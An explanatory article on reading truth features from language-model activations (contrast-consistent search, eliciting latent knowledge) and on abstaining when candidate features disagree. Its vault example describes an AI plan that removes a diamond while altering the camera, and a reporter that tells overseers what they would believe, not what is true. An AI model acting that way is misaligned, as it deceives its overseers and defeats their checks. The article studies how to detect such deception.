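# Abstaining when candidate truth features in a language model disagree

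## Why a model may hold several features that look like truth

Abstaining on disagreement is a proposed rule for getting trustworthy answers from a language model by reading its internal state instead of its output. The output can be false because developers train these models to imitate human text, which contains errors, or to produce text that human raters score highly, and raters miss errors too. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for a quantity that tracks whether a statement is true. They may find several that all behave as truth should, and have too few trusted answers to tell which is the right one. Instead of picking one, the system gives an answer when all these candidates agree on it and otherwise abstains.

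### Reading truth off a model's activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer computes from the layer before. A probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input and outputs a probability, here that a statement is true. Most probes in this field are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along that direction, the higher the probability.

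Probes are usually trained to match the labels on a few thousand statements that people have marked true or false. This doesn't help with questions whose answers people don't know, which are the ones where reading a model's internals would be most valuable. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It starts from the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, a logical structure that few other features should share.

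CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this $x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). The two texts form a contrast pair. The model processes both, and CCS records the activations. Two things now separate the members of a pair: the last word differs, and one text is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts from every "Yes" activation the average over all the "Yes" texts, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then looks for the probe $p$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

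$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy it. The second part, the confidence term, penalises that probe, because the term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. On its own, the confidence term would allow a different useless probe, one that calls everything false, but the consistency term penalises that one. Suppose a probe gives "Cats are mammals" 0.9 and its denial 0.2. The consistency term is then 0.01 and the confidence term 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which here gives 0.85 for "Yes".

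This loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". If every probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$, a consistent pair incurs the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong are equally good solutions. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation scored higher on the test data. This is a small use of labels in a method that otherwise has none, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. They also described a way to find the orientation without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, then "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true, so the side where "both are true" lands is the false side. This is the mildest case of the problem, because only one bit of information is missing. In the worse cases below, several solutions pass the consistency checks, and choosing among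 them requires information from elsewhere.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers, adjusted to balance yes and no, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a second test, which attracted more interest, Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers in front of each question (one placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon). The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model stayed at 83.8%. This is thin evidence that a model retains knowledge when its output is wrong, because most of the other models barely reacted to the prefix, and prefixes with correct answers had similar effects. The drop may reflect an odd-looking prompt more than false answers misleading the model.

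CCS is now mostly of historical interest and used as a baseline. The label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scored 77% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 67% for CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that CCS and most of its rivals tend to pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the data, whether or not that feature is truth. CCS matters here because it turned "behaves like truth" into something one can compute, which made it possible to ask how many features behave that way.

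Later work suggests that many directions can pass the negation test without tracking truth. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. On simple statements about cities, full CCS was 99% accurate. Accuracy was 98% with only the confidence term and 70% with only the consistency term. They explain that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with little variation, every pair looks consistent because both probabilities are near 0.5, even if the direction carries no information about truth. CCS therefore succeeds on easy datasets largely because the activations there vary strongly with truth. On less tidy datasets, the results depended heavily on the random starting point. Over 30 starts, accuracy on one set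 of inference questions averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to contrast pairs that fail to isolate a single feature, which is the situation that a rule for several candidates has to handle.

### The diamond in the vault

Many of these surplus directions are presumably meaningless and would be removed by a further test. A direction with a definite meaning is more worrying. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report that predates CCS, gives the argument for expecting one.

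Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's many sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with the diamond gone and the camera altered so that the screen still shows a diamond on its pedestal. People would approve that footage, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the camera no longer shows the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such information out. More cameras might help, but a sufficiently elaborate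 plan could defeat those too, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even then.

The obvious approach is to attach a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People can train the reporter on easy situations, where a clumsy system runs the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened. They hope it will keep answering correctly in hard situations.

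Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's own information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's information. It uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person would conclude, and reports that conclusion. People reach the right conclusion in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers and incur the same loss. They differ only where a person would be wrong, which is where a reporter is needed. If the people who label the training data make some mistakes, the human simulator even fits the labels better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

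A language model can have one feature that tracks what is true and another that tracks what people believe, since representing people's beliefs makes it easier to predict what they write. The human-belief feature gives a statement and its negation opposite values, often confidently, so nothing in the CCS loss would reject it. It also matches the truth on nearly everything that people can check.

### What training on answers cannot settle

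In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a theorem about the vault problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment, the AI system and the evaluator of its answers in one causal diagram. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's own model of the world. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct.

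The theorem gives four conditions under which a training procedure may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The conditions are that (1) training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, (2) the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, (3) the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training, and (4) the procedure might output any system that performs optimally in training. As long as the evaluator is always right, answering what is true and answering what the evaluator will think require the same behaviour. The evaluation simulator, which does the second, therefore performs optimally in training but gives a wrong answer in the first situation where the evaluator is mistaken. A companion result covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every optimal system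 is an evaluation simulator.

The paper's title is broader than its result. The theorem covers feedback-based training that depends only on the system's behaviour. It shows that such training *may* go wrong, but not how likely this is. A procedure that for some reason favours honest reporters over equally accurate simulators would not meet the fourth condition. The theorem also does not cover methods that read a model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods among the directions they would like others to pursue.

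So the theorem does not apply to probes, but the difficulty behind it partly remains. If two internal features take the same value on every statement that has a trusted label, those labels cannot distinguish them. Unlike behavioural training, access to the internals lets researchers inspect both features and compare their values on unlabelled questions.

### How many candidates to expect

How useful that is depends on how many such features there are. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has argued that there should be very few. The argument concerns a future language model with knowledge beyond any human's, and it runs through four hypotheses:

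1. The model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. Whether a statement is true, and whether a person would think it true, are both useful for predicting text. Whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true is rarely worth computing unless the prompt asks.
2. Researchers can find all of these features. A search like CCS finds one, then looks for another that also achieves low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
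3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Researchers can work out which one that is, again without labels.

Burns put the uncertainty left after the third step at 1 to 3 bits. Each bit halves the field, so this means between two and eight candidates, and he thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not change the picture much. Three candidates get names: what the model believes, what a human would say, and what a misaligned AI system would say. ("Believes" is shorthand here for the information that the model's own predictions draw on.)

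For the fourth hypothesis, Burns offered two tests. The first uses questions that no human can answer to distinguish the model's belief from the human-belief feature. On these questions, the human-belief feature should be around 50%, while the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%. One objection is that people are often confident and wrong, especially when someone has deceived them, and a faithful human-belief feature would reflect that. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people clearly have no opinion. That seems right, although it assumes that a feature identified on such questions means the same thing on all others.

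The misaligned candidate is harder to tell apart from the honest one, because an imagined misaligned superintelligence would also be confident about questions that humans can't answer. Burns suggested that lying takes deliberate effort, so a model simulating a liar should also represent when the liar lies. The simulated system is lying wherever the two remaining candidates disagree, so those disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the misaligned candidate than from those behind the honest one. Burns presented this as a rough sketch, and it is much more speculative than the first test.

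The first hypothesis has drawn the most criticism. Language models are good at role-play, and a model that can write as an anarchist or a banker might have a truth-like feature for each persona, which would make hundreds. A simple construction also shows how the number of features could grow exponentially with the number of facts. Suppose a model stores $d$ unrelated facts, each on its own axis, with 1 for asserting the fact and −1 for denying it. Any list of $d$ plus and minus ones can then serve as a probe direction. It gives the assertion and denial of each fact opposite scores of equal size, so with suitable scaling the probe satisfies both terms of the CCS loss. There are $2^d$ such lists, one for each way of declaring the facts true or false, so ten facts already give 1,024, the upper end of Burns's range. Real networks are surely less tidy, but they may well store facts in blocks,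 such as what one political party believes and the other denies, and a direction can combine these blocks in any way.

Defenders of a small number answer, correctly, that a network with finitely many parameters cannot compute exponentially many separate, useful quantities. But the two sides mean different things by "feature". The defenders count the quantities that a model computes and uses, while their opponents count all the directions that pass the test, which are what a search returns. Stricter logical tests would remove some of these directions. For example, a candidate that rates "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also rate "Q" as true. But logical tests can remove only incoherent candidates, and any assignment of true and false to independent facts is coherent, even a thoroughly mistaken one. Burns's figure of a few bits is therefore believable only for a search that adds another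 filter, such as how prominent a feature is or whether the model's later computation depends on it.

### The rule

If all four of Burns's hypotheses held, there would be no need to abstain. Researchers would identify the feature that tracks truth and read every answer from it. The rule is for people who accept the first three and do not want to stake anything on the fourth. They start with all the candidate truth features that the search has found, and discard every one that fails an available consistency check or contradicts a trusted label. The ones left are the surviving candidates. For each new question, the rule is then:

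> If all surviving candidates give the same answer, return that answer. Otherwise return no answer and raise a flag.

After flagging a question, the system can refuse to answer, prompt an investigation, or defer to a person or another process. In the vault example, suppose that two candidates survive, the model-belief feature and the human-belief feature. On an ordinary night, both indicate that the diamond is on its pedestal, and the system reports that it is there. On the night the camera is tampered with, the human-belief feature still indicates that the diamond is there, but the model-belief feature indicates that it is gone, so the system raises a flag. The owner can then check the vault without knowing which feature is which.

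## What counts as disagreement between candidates

The system accepts an answer only if all surviving candidates agree on it. But probes output probabilities, and 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes" even though 0.51 is close to even odds. The system's designer therefore has to choose a measure of disagreement and a threshold above which the system flags a question, and different choices lead to different questions being flagged.

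### Counting votes or measuring spread

The simplest measure turns each probability into a verdict, "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below, and raises a flag if the verdicts differ. Vote entropy also takes into account how evenly the votes split. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) used it to decide which examples were worth paying a person to label. If $V_c$ of $k$ candidates vote for answer $c$, the vote entropy on a yes-no question is

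$$D = -\sum_{c} \frac{V_c}{k}\log_2\frac{V_c}{k}$$

This is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With eight candidates, a single dissenter gives 0.54.

Two other measures also count votes. The first is the chance that two candidates picked at random give different verdicts, and the second is the share of candidates that disagree with the majority. Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* that, on average, the second is at least half the first and at most equal to it. On yes-no questions, both measures and vote entropy depend only on the size of the minority and rise with it, so all three rank questions in the same order.

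Other measures use the probabilities themselves. One is the range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) describes two classifiers that perform almost equally well and give the same verdict on every example. For one example, the first gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40%, so the range can reveal a disagreement that a rule based on verdicts would miss.

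Verdicts can also exaggerate a conflict. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, point out that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical but fall on opposite sides of the line. An example in *Committee-Based Sample Selection* shows how far this can distort a ranking. Four models estimate the chance that a coin lands heads. For a blue coin the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, and for a green coin 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Vote entropy is 1 for blue and 0.81 for green, even though the green estimates spread almost five times as widely. The ranking makes sense for buying labels, where the aim is to find out on which side of 0.5 a case falls. It makes less sense for deciding whether to trust an answer, because the four models agree that the blue coin is close to fair. (A system that doesn't flag such a question should of course return "undecided" and not "yes".)

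The last measure is the average distance between two candidates' probabilities over all pairs. A single outlier can make the range large, while the average distance depends on how many candidates are on each side. If nine candidates output 0.95 and one outputs 0.05, the range is 0.90 and the average distance is 0.18. If the ten split evenly between those values, the range stays the same and the average distance rises to 0.50.

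The table applies four measures to three candidates. A is the model-belief feature, B is the human-belief feature, and C is an unidentified feature. The thresholds are 0.5 for vote entropy and 0.3 for both range and average distance.

| Question | A | B | C | Opposite verdicts | Vote entropy | Range | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fact that everyone knows | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | no | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
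| 2. A question that neither people nor the model can settle | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | **flag** | 0.92 **flag** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3. A question that only the model can settle | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.90 | no | 0 | 0.40 **flag** | 0.27 |
| 4. Another such question | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.90 | **flag** | 0.92 **flag** | 0.44 **flag** | 0.29 |
| 5. Is the diamond there? (camera tampered with) | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.10 | **flag** | 0.92 **flag** | 0.91 **flag** | 0.61 **flag** |

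Only the tampered camera question triggers all four measures. The columns overlap partly because there are only three candidates. Three votes can split only two against one, so vote entropy adds nothing to the verdict rule. The average pairwise distance between three numbers is always two thirds of their range, so a threshold of 0.2 would have made the last two columns flag the same questions. With four or more candidates, the two measures in each pair can give different information.

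### An undecided candidate against a confident one

Questions 3 and 4 are the case that Burns described, with a confident model belief and a human-belief feature near 50%. Moving B from 0.52 to 0.48 is not a meaningful change, but it determines whether the verdict rule flags the question. If B scatters evenly around 0.5 on such questions, the verdict rule flags about half of them, more or less at random, while a range rule flags them all.

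When one candidate gives a definite answer and another is undecided, it is debatable whether they disagree. The argument against counting this as disagreement is that an undecided candidate doesn't contradict the other. A system that flags these questions also abstains wherever the model has information that people lack, and those are the questions for which people wanted to read its internals.

The argument for flagging is that the same numbers can arise in another way. Suppose people firmly believe something without good evidence, and the model represents the matter as open. The human-belief feature is then at 0.92 and the model-belief feature at 0.52, so the confident answer is only a popular conviction. Because the system doesn't know which candidate is which, it can't accept the confident answer in the first situation without also accepting it in this one. Abstaining was meant to avoid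 depending on identifying the candidates, and a rule that accepts whichever candidate is confident brings that dependence back. Given that purpose, the system should flag both situations.

The flag for disagreement need not be the same as the one for question 5. A contradiction could be defined as at least one candidate above 0.8 and another below 0.2. In that case, at least one candidate is confidently wrong, which may mean that someone has tampered with the evidence, so the case is worth investigating. When one candidate is confident and another is undecided, ignorance is enough to explain the difference. If the stakes are low, the system might give the confident answer and note that not all candidates support it. These milder disagreements are also worth recording, because they supply data for Burns's test for identifying the human-belief feature.

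A reading near 0.5 can also be an artefact of averaging. CCS averages the probability it gives a statement with one minus the probability it gives the negation, so a probe that gives 0.95 to both ends up at exactly 0.5. The blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that CCS probes often do this on questions outside their training set. Such a candidate is incoherent on that question rather than undecided, and only the two probabilities before averaging distinguish these cases.

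### Signs, scales and duplicates

All of these measures assume that the candidates' outputs mean the same thing. For probes from an unsupervised search, that takes some work.

Candidates need their signs fixed before they are compared, because the CCS loss doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true". If only one candidate has the wrong sign, it contradicts the others on nearly every question, which is easy to notice, but if all of them have the wrong sign, they agree on false answers and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. A few trusted labels are enough to fix the signs of good candidates. With 11 labels and independent errors, a majority vote picks the wrong sign in about 0.3% of cases for a candidate that is right 85% of the time, and in 25% of cases for one that is right only 60% of the time.

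The second job is calibration, which means adjusting a probe so that about 80% of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are true. Raw CCS outputs can be poorly calibrated. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained probes on two parts of the model UnifiedQA: the encoder, which processes the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On one set of yes-no questions, the encoder probe's outputs were much more confident, but it was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe. A range computed from the two probes' raw outputs would therefore mean very little, and Fry and colleagues recommend no longer treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

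A common remedy is to fit a curve for each candidate that converts each raw score into the fraction of trusted statements with that score that are true. The encoder probe would then output about 0.5 for everything, and a range rule would flag every question on which another candidate is confident. It is better to discard such a probe than to keep it. If the candidates get nearly all trusted questions right with high scores, those questions also provide almost no information for fitting the middle of the curve, where many hard questions fall. An alternative that requires no labels is to replace each score with its rank among the candidate's scores on a large set of questions. But this spreads each candidate's scores evenly over the whole scale, which hides the case in which the human-belief feature moves to 0.5 on a whole class of questions.

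The third job is to merge duplicate candidates. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes running CCS 20 times on the same activations, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first round and only slightly over all 20. The 20 directions could be 20 candidates or one candidate found 20 times. In a reply to the post, one of the CCS paper's authors argued that directions are equivalent for this purpose if they sort statements into the same true and false groups.

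The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they disagree. A probe's output depends only on how activations vary, so two directions can be far apart and still give nearly the same scores. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports directions about 73 degrees apart that separate harmful from harmless requests almost equally well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), three standard methods for predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow yielded three different directions, all of which separate the outcomes. Neither study is about truth, but the same geometry applies to truth directions.

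It makes more sense to compare answers, as Fry and colleagues suggest for future work. If two candidates have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and err independently, they agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of yes-no questions, or 82% if each is 90% accurate. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), CCS and a simpler method that takes the direction of greatest variation always agreed more than this formula predicts. So even candidates from different methods may partly duplicate each other.

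Merging duplicate candidates matters most for measures that average. If two candidates output 0.9 and one outputs 0.1, vote entropy is 0.92 and the average pairwise distance is 0.53. Adding seven more copies of the first candidate lowers these to 0.47 and 0.16, although the copies provide no new evidence. The range stays at 0.8. Hsu and Calmon require that adding a model never lower a measure of disagreement. However, noise inflates the range. If the outputs of near-identical candidates differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected range is more than three times as large for 20 candidates as for two. Averaging the outputs within each group of duplicates before taking the range removes most of this effect.

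Merging candidates because they agree on trusted questions would defeat the purpose, since the human-belief and model-belief features agree on practically all of those questions and would be merged. The comparison has to use unlabelled questions on which people might well be wrong.

### How much error a surviving candidate may make

No probe is perfect, so discarding every candidate that contradicts a single trusted label would be too strict. How much error to tolerate is a familiar question in statistics, where many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set of near-equally good models is called a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these sets are large in practice and include models with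 very different structures that perform equally well.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned this into measures of conflict. They start from a baseline classifier $h_0$, normally the one with the lowest error rate $R(h_0)$, and collect every classifier whose error rate is at most $R(h_0) + \varepsilon$. They then compute two numbers:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one classifier in the set contradicts the baseline.
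- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single classifier in the set contradicts the baseline.

In the smallest example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, four linear classifiers are each wrong on a different quarter of 100 points. Any two of them differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Exactly one classifier is wrong on each point, so the four disagree on every point and ambiguity is 100%. Two yes-no classifiers can differ only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed $2R(h_0) + \varepsilon$, where $R(h_0)$ is the baseline classifier's error rate and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed in a competing classifier. Ambiguity can exceed this bound because each additional classifier can be wrong on different points.

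Ambiguity is the relevant measure for abstention because it equals the share of questions that a verdict rule would flag. Learning theorists call these questions the disagreement region when the set of candidates contains every hypothesis that fits the labels. Ambiguity can be large even for a small tolerance in accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on over 17% of people. Across all classifiers within that tolerance, 44% of people could receive a different prediction. Watson-Daniels and colleagues extend both measures to probabilities by counting a conflict only when a model's probability differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount $\delta$. An abstaining system has no baseline because it prefers no candidate, so the natural substitute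 is the width of the range of the candidates' probabilities.

Marx and colleagues advise setting $\varepsilon$ large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use. One way to estimate how large is to recompute the error rates on many random resamples of the data. If a candidate is right on 95% of 100 trusted questions, its accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 3 points to the leader is no reason to discard a candidate.

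A feature should be allowed to disagree with some of the trusted labels and still count as a truth candidate, because some of those labels may be wrong. The human-belief feature fits the wrong labels better than the truth feature does, so requiring candidates to match every label would rule out the truth feature and keep the human-belief feature. The allowed rate of disagreement should therefore be higher than the plausible error rate of the labels.

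Keeping only the top-ranked candidate is also risky. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search in CCS with a calculation that returns all contrast-consistent directions in order of strength. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the strongest direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second strongest, which was 70% accurate, probably tracked truth.

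The standard for admitting candidates can also be too loose. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that untrained random directions average 75% accuracy on some easy datasets once labels have fixed their sign, so 75% on such data is no evidence that a candidate means anything. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a CCS loss of 0.2, which makes 0.2 a natural ceiling for the loss. But some CCS probes exceeded it on new questions and still answered most of them correctly, so a cap on the loss is safer after calibration than before. When in doubt, it seems better to keep a candidate, because people will notice the extra flags if there are too many candidates but won't notice if the search has discarded the one that tracks truth.

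### Setting the threshold from trusted questions

One can choose the threshold by judgement, for example by deciding that a range of 0.3 matters for the decision at hand, or derive it from trusted questions that were not used to train or calibrate the probes. In the second case, the system computes the range on each trusted question and takes a high quantile of those ranges as the threshold. If 95% of the trusted questions have a range below 0.12, the threshold is 0.12.

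Conformal methods make this precise for small samples. Suppose there are $n$ trusted questions. In the form given by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, adapted so that large ranges count as unusual, a new question gets the value

$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of trusted questions with at least as large a range}}{n+1}$$

and the system raises a flag if $u \le \alpha$. With 99 trusted questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, it flags a new question if at most four trusted ones have a range as large. If the new question comes from the same population as the trusted ones, the chance of a flag is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of ranges looks like. With fewer than 19 trusted questions, $u$ can never be as low as 0.05, so a system with this setting would never flag anything.

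The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible sets of trusted questions. Bates and colleagues stress that the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 99 questions, it exceeds 8% for about one set in eleven. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a high rate persists because every new question is compared with the same set. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that keeps the rate within the chosen limit for, say, 90% of possible sets, but it flags fewer real outliers.

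The more serious difficulty is the condition about the population. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) states formally that the scores of the trusted cases and of the normal new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Trusted questions are trusted because people can answer them, which isn't true of the questions that matter most. On the latter, the human-belief feature drifts towards 0.5 and the range widens even when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 0.12 set on easy questions would flag question 3 in the table and almost every question like it. The nominal 5% is then no guide to the actual rate of false alarms. The method also doesn't guarantee that it will catch the questions on which something is wrong, since it controls only false alarms.

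Harder trusted questions would narrow the gap. They could come from forecasts made before an event and scored after it, or from questions that specialists can answer but the people whose beliefs the model has mostly learned cannot. Such questions are easier to collect than labels because computing the range doesn't require the answers, only some assurance that nothing unusual is going on. Grouping questions by difficulty and setting a separate threshold for each group would also help, but only at levels of difficulty where there are still trusted questions.

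## What agreement guarantees if the truth is among the candidates

A threshold set from trusted questions controls only false alarms. For the simplest form of the rule, which compares yes-or-no verdicts, learning theory also bounds how often the system accepts a wrong answer. If the truth is among the candidates and the trusted labels are correct, any answer that all surviving candidates agree on is correct. It is less clear how many questions such a rule answers and whether truth probes meet its premises.

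### Version space and disagreement region

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible questions and $\mathcal{F}$ a set of hypotheses, each of which answers every question with yes or no. One of them, the target $f^*$, always gives the true answer. A learner knows $\mathcal{F}$ but not which member is the target. It receives $m$ questions $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The version space, a term that goes back to work by Tom Mitchell in 1977, is the set of hypotheses that fit all these labels:

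$$V = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m \}$$

The disagreement region is the set of questions on which at least two members of the version space differ:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{ x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some } f, g \in V \}$$

Suppose every statement has a score between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis classifies a statement as true if the score reaches a certain cut-off. The learner sees a false statement with score 0.3 and a true one with score 0.6. Every cut-off above 0.3 and up to 0.6 fits both labels. These cut-offs all classify a score of 0.2 as false and 0.7 as true, but they disagree on every score between 0.3 and 0.6. A third label at 0.5 would shrink this region of disagreement from one side. For truth probes, the surviving candidates correspond to the version space.

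### Why a unanimous answer is never wrong

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied a rule they call the consistent selective strategy, which answers a question only if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer.

A method that answers only when all members of $V$ agree never errs. The labels come from $f^*$, so $f^*$ fits all of them and belongs to $V$. If every member of $V$ gives the same answer to a question, $f^*$ gives that answer too, so the answer is true.

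No rule with the same guarantee can answer more questions. Suppose a rule answers a question $x_0$ in the disagreement region. Two hypotheses in $V$ give opposite answers to $x_0$, so the rule's answer contradicts one of them. If that hypothesis were the target, the learner would have received the same labels, since every hypothesis in $V$ fits them, and the rule would have given the same answer and been wrong. So a rule that never errs, whichever hypothesis is the target, must abstain on the whole disagreement region.

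The first half of the argument does not depend on where the questions come from. It holds even if the labels all concern easy questions and the later questions are hard, or if an opponent chooses the later questions. Most guarantees in machine learning, including the one behind conformal thresholds, require new cases to resemble the old ones. A guarantee without this requirement is very useful in the vault example, because people can label only ordinary nights.

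The second half applies only to rules that must be right with certainty. A designer who accepts a small error rate, or has reason to think some candidates are more likely than others, can answer some of the questions on which candidates disagree. Rules that compare probabilities can also fall outside the guarantee. For example, a rule with a range threshold of 0.3 doesn't flag candidates at 0.40 and 0.60, even though their verdicts differ, so the guarantee doesn't cover a "yes" or "no" on that question.

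Rivest and Sloan described this idea in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), before it had its name. They wanted a learner to produce a program that outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is always correct when it outputs "yes" or "no". They call this property reliability. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is trivially reliable, so they also required that, with high probability, the program outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs.

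Their main example is the definition of a dependent in US tax law. A teacher starts with simple parts of the definition, such as "is under 19 or in college", then moves on to parts built from them. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples and accepts a result only if all of them agree. The resulting program might output "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents are all dead, where an ordinary classifier would guess. The user can also trace the doubt to a particular part of the definition and ask the teacher for more examples of it. Disagreement between truth features can't be traced this way, because each feature gives only an answer for the whole question.

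In 2004, Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov applied unanimous voting to classifiers that separate the two classes with a plane. In their experiments, 100% of its answers were correct, but it left some cases unanswered.

### How many questions the rule answers

A rule that never errs is of little use if it hardly ever answers. For a finite set of hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a lower limit on coverage, the share of questions that the rule answers. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of labelled questions,

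$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal{F}| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of hypotheses. With eight candidates, 100 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule answers at least 91% of questions. With 20 labels the limit falls to 57%. With 1,024 candidates, the formula promises nothing until there are more than 700 labels, and 90% coverage takes about 7,100.

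The proof covers every group of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. Such a group can be the version space only if none of the $m$ labelled questions falls in its disagreement region, and the probability of that is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $2^{|\mathcal{F}|}$ such groups, so the probability that any of them is the version space is at most $2^{|\mathcal{F}|}(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

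Unlike the guarantee against errors, this bound requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of those that come later. Labels from ordinary nights at the vault don't meet this requirement, so the human-belief and model-belief features can both fit any number of those labels and still disagree on most of the nights that matter.

The number of labels needed here grows with the number of hypotheses, rather than with its logarithm as in ordinary learning. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no proof could improve this by more than a constant factor. In their example, there are $n$ rare questions and $n$ hypotheses, and each hypothesis answers "yes" to its own rare question and "no" to everything else. A "no" label on a rare question eliminates only one hypothesis, so the rule has to abstain on each rare question until it sees that question's label or the single "yes" label.

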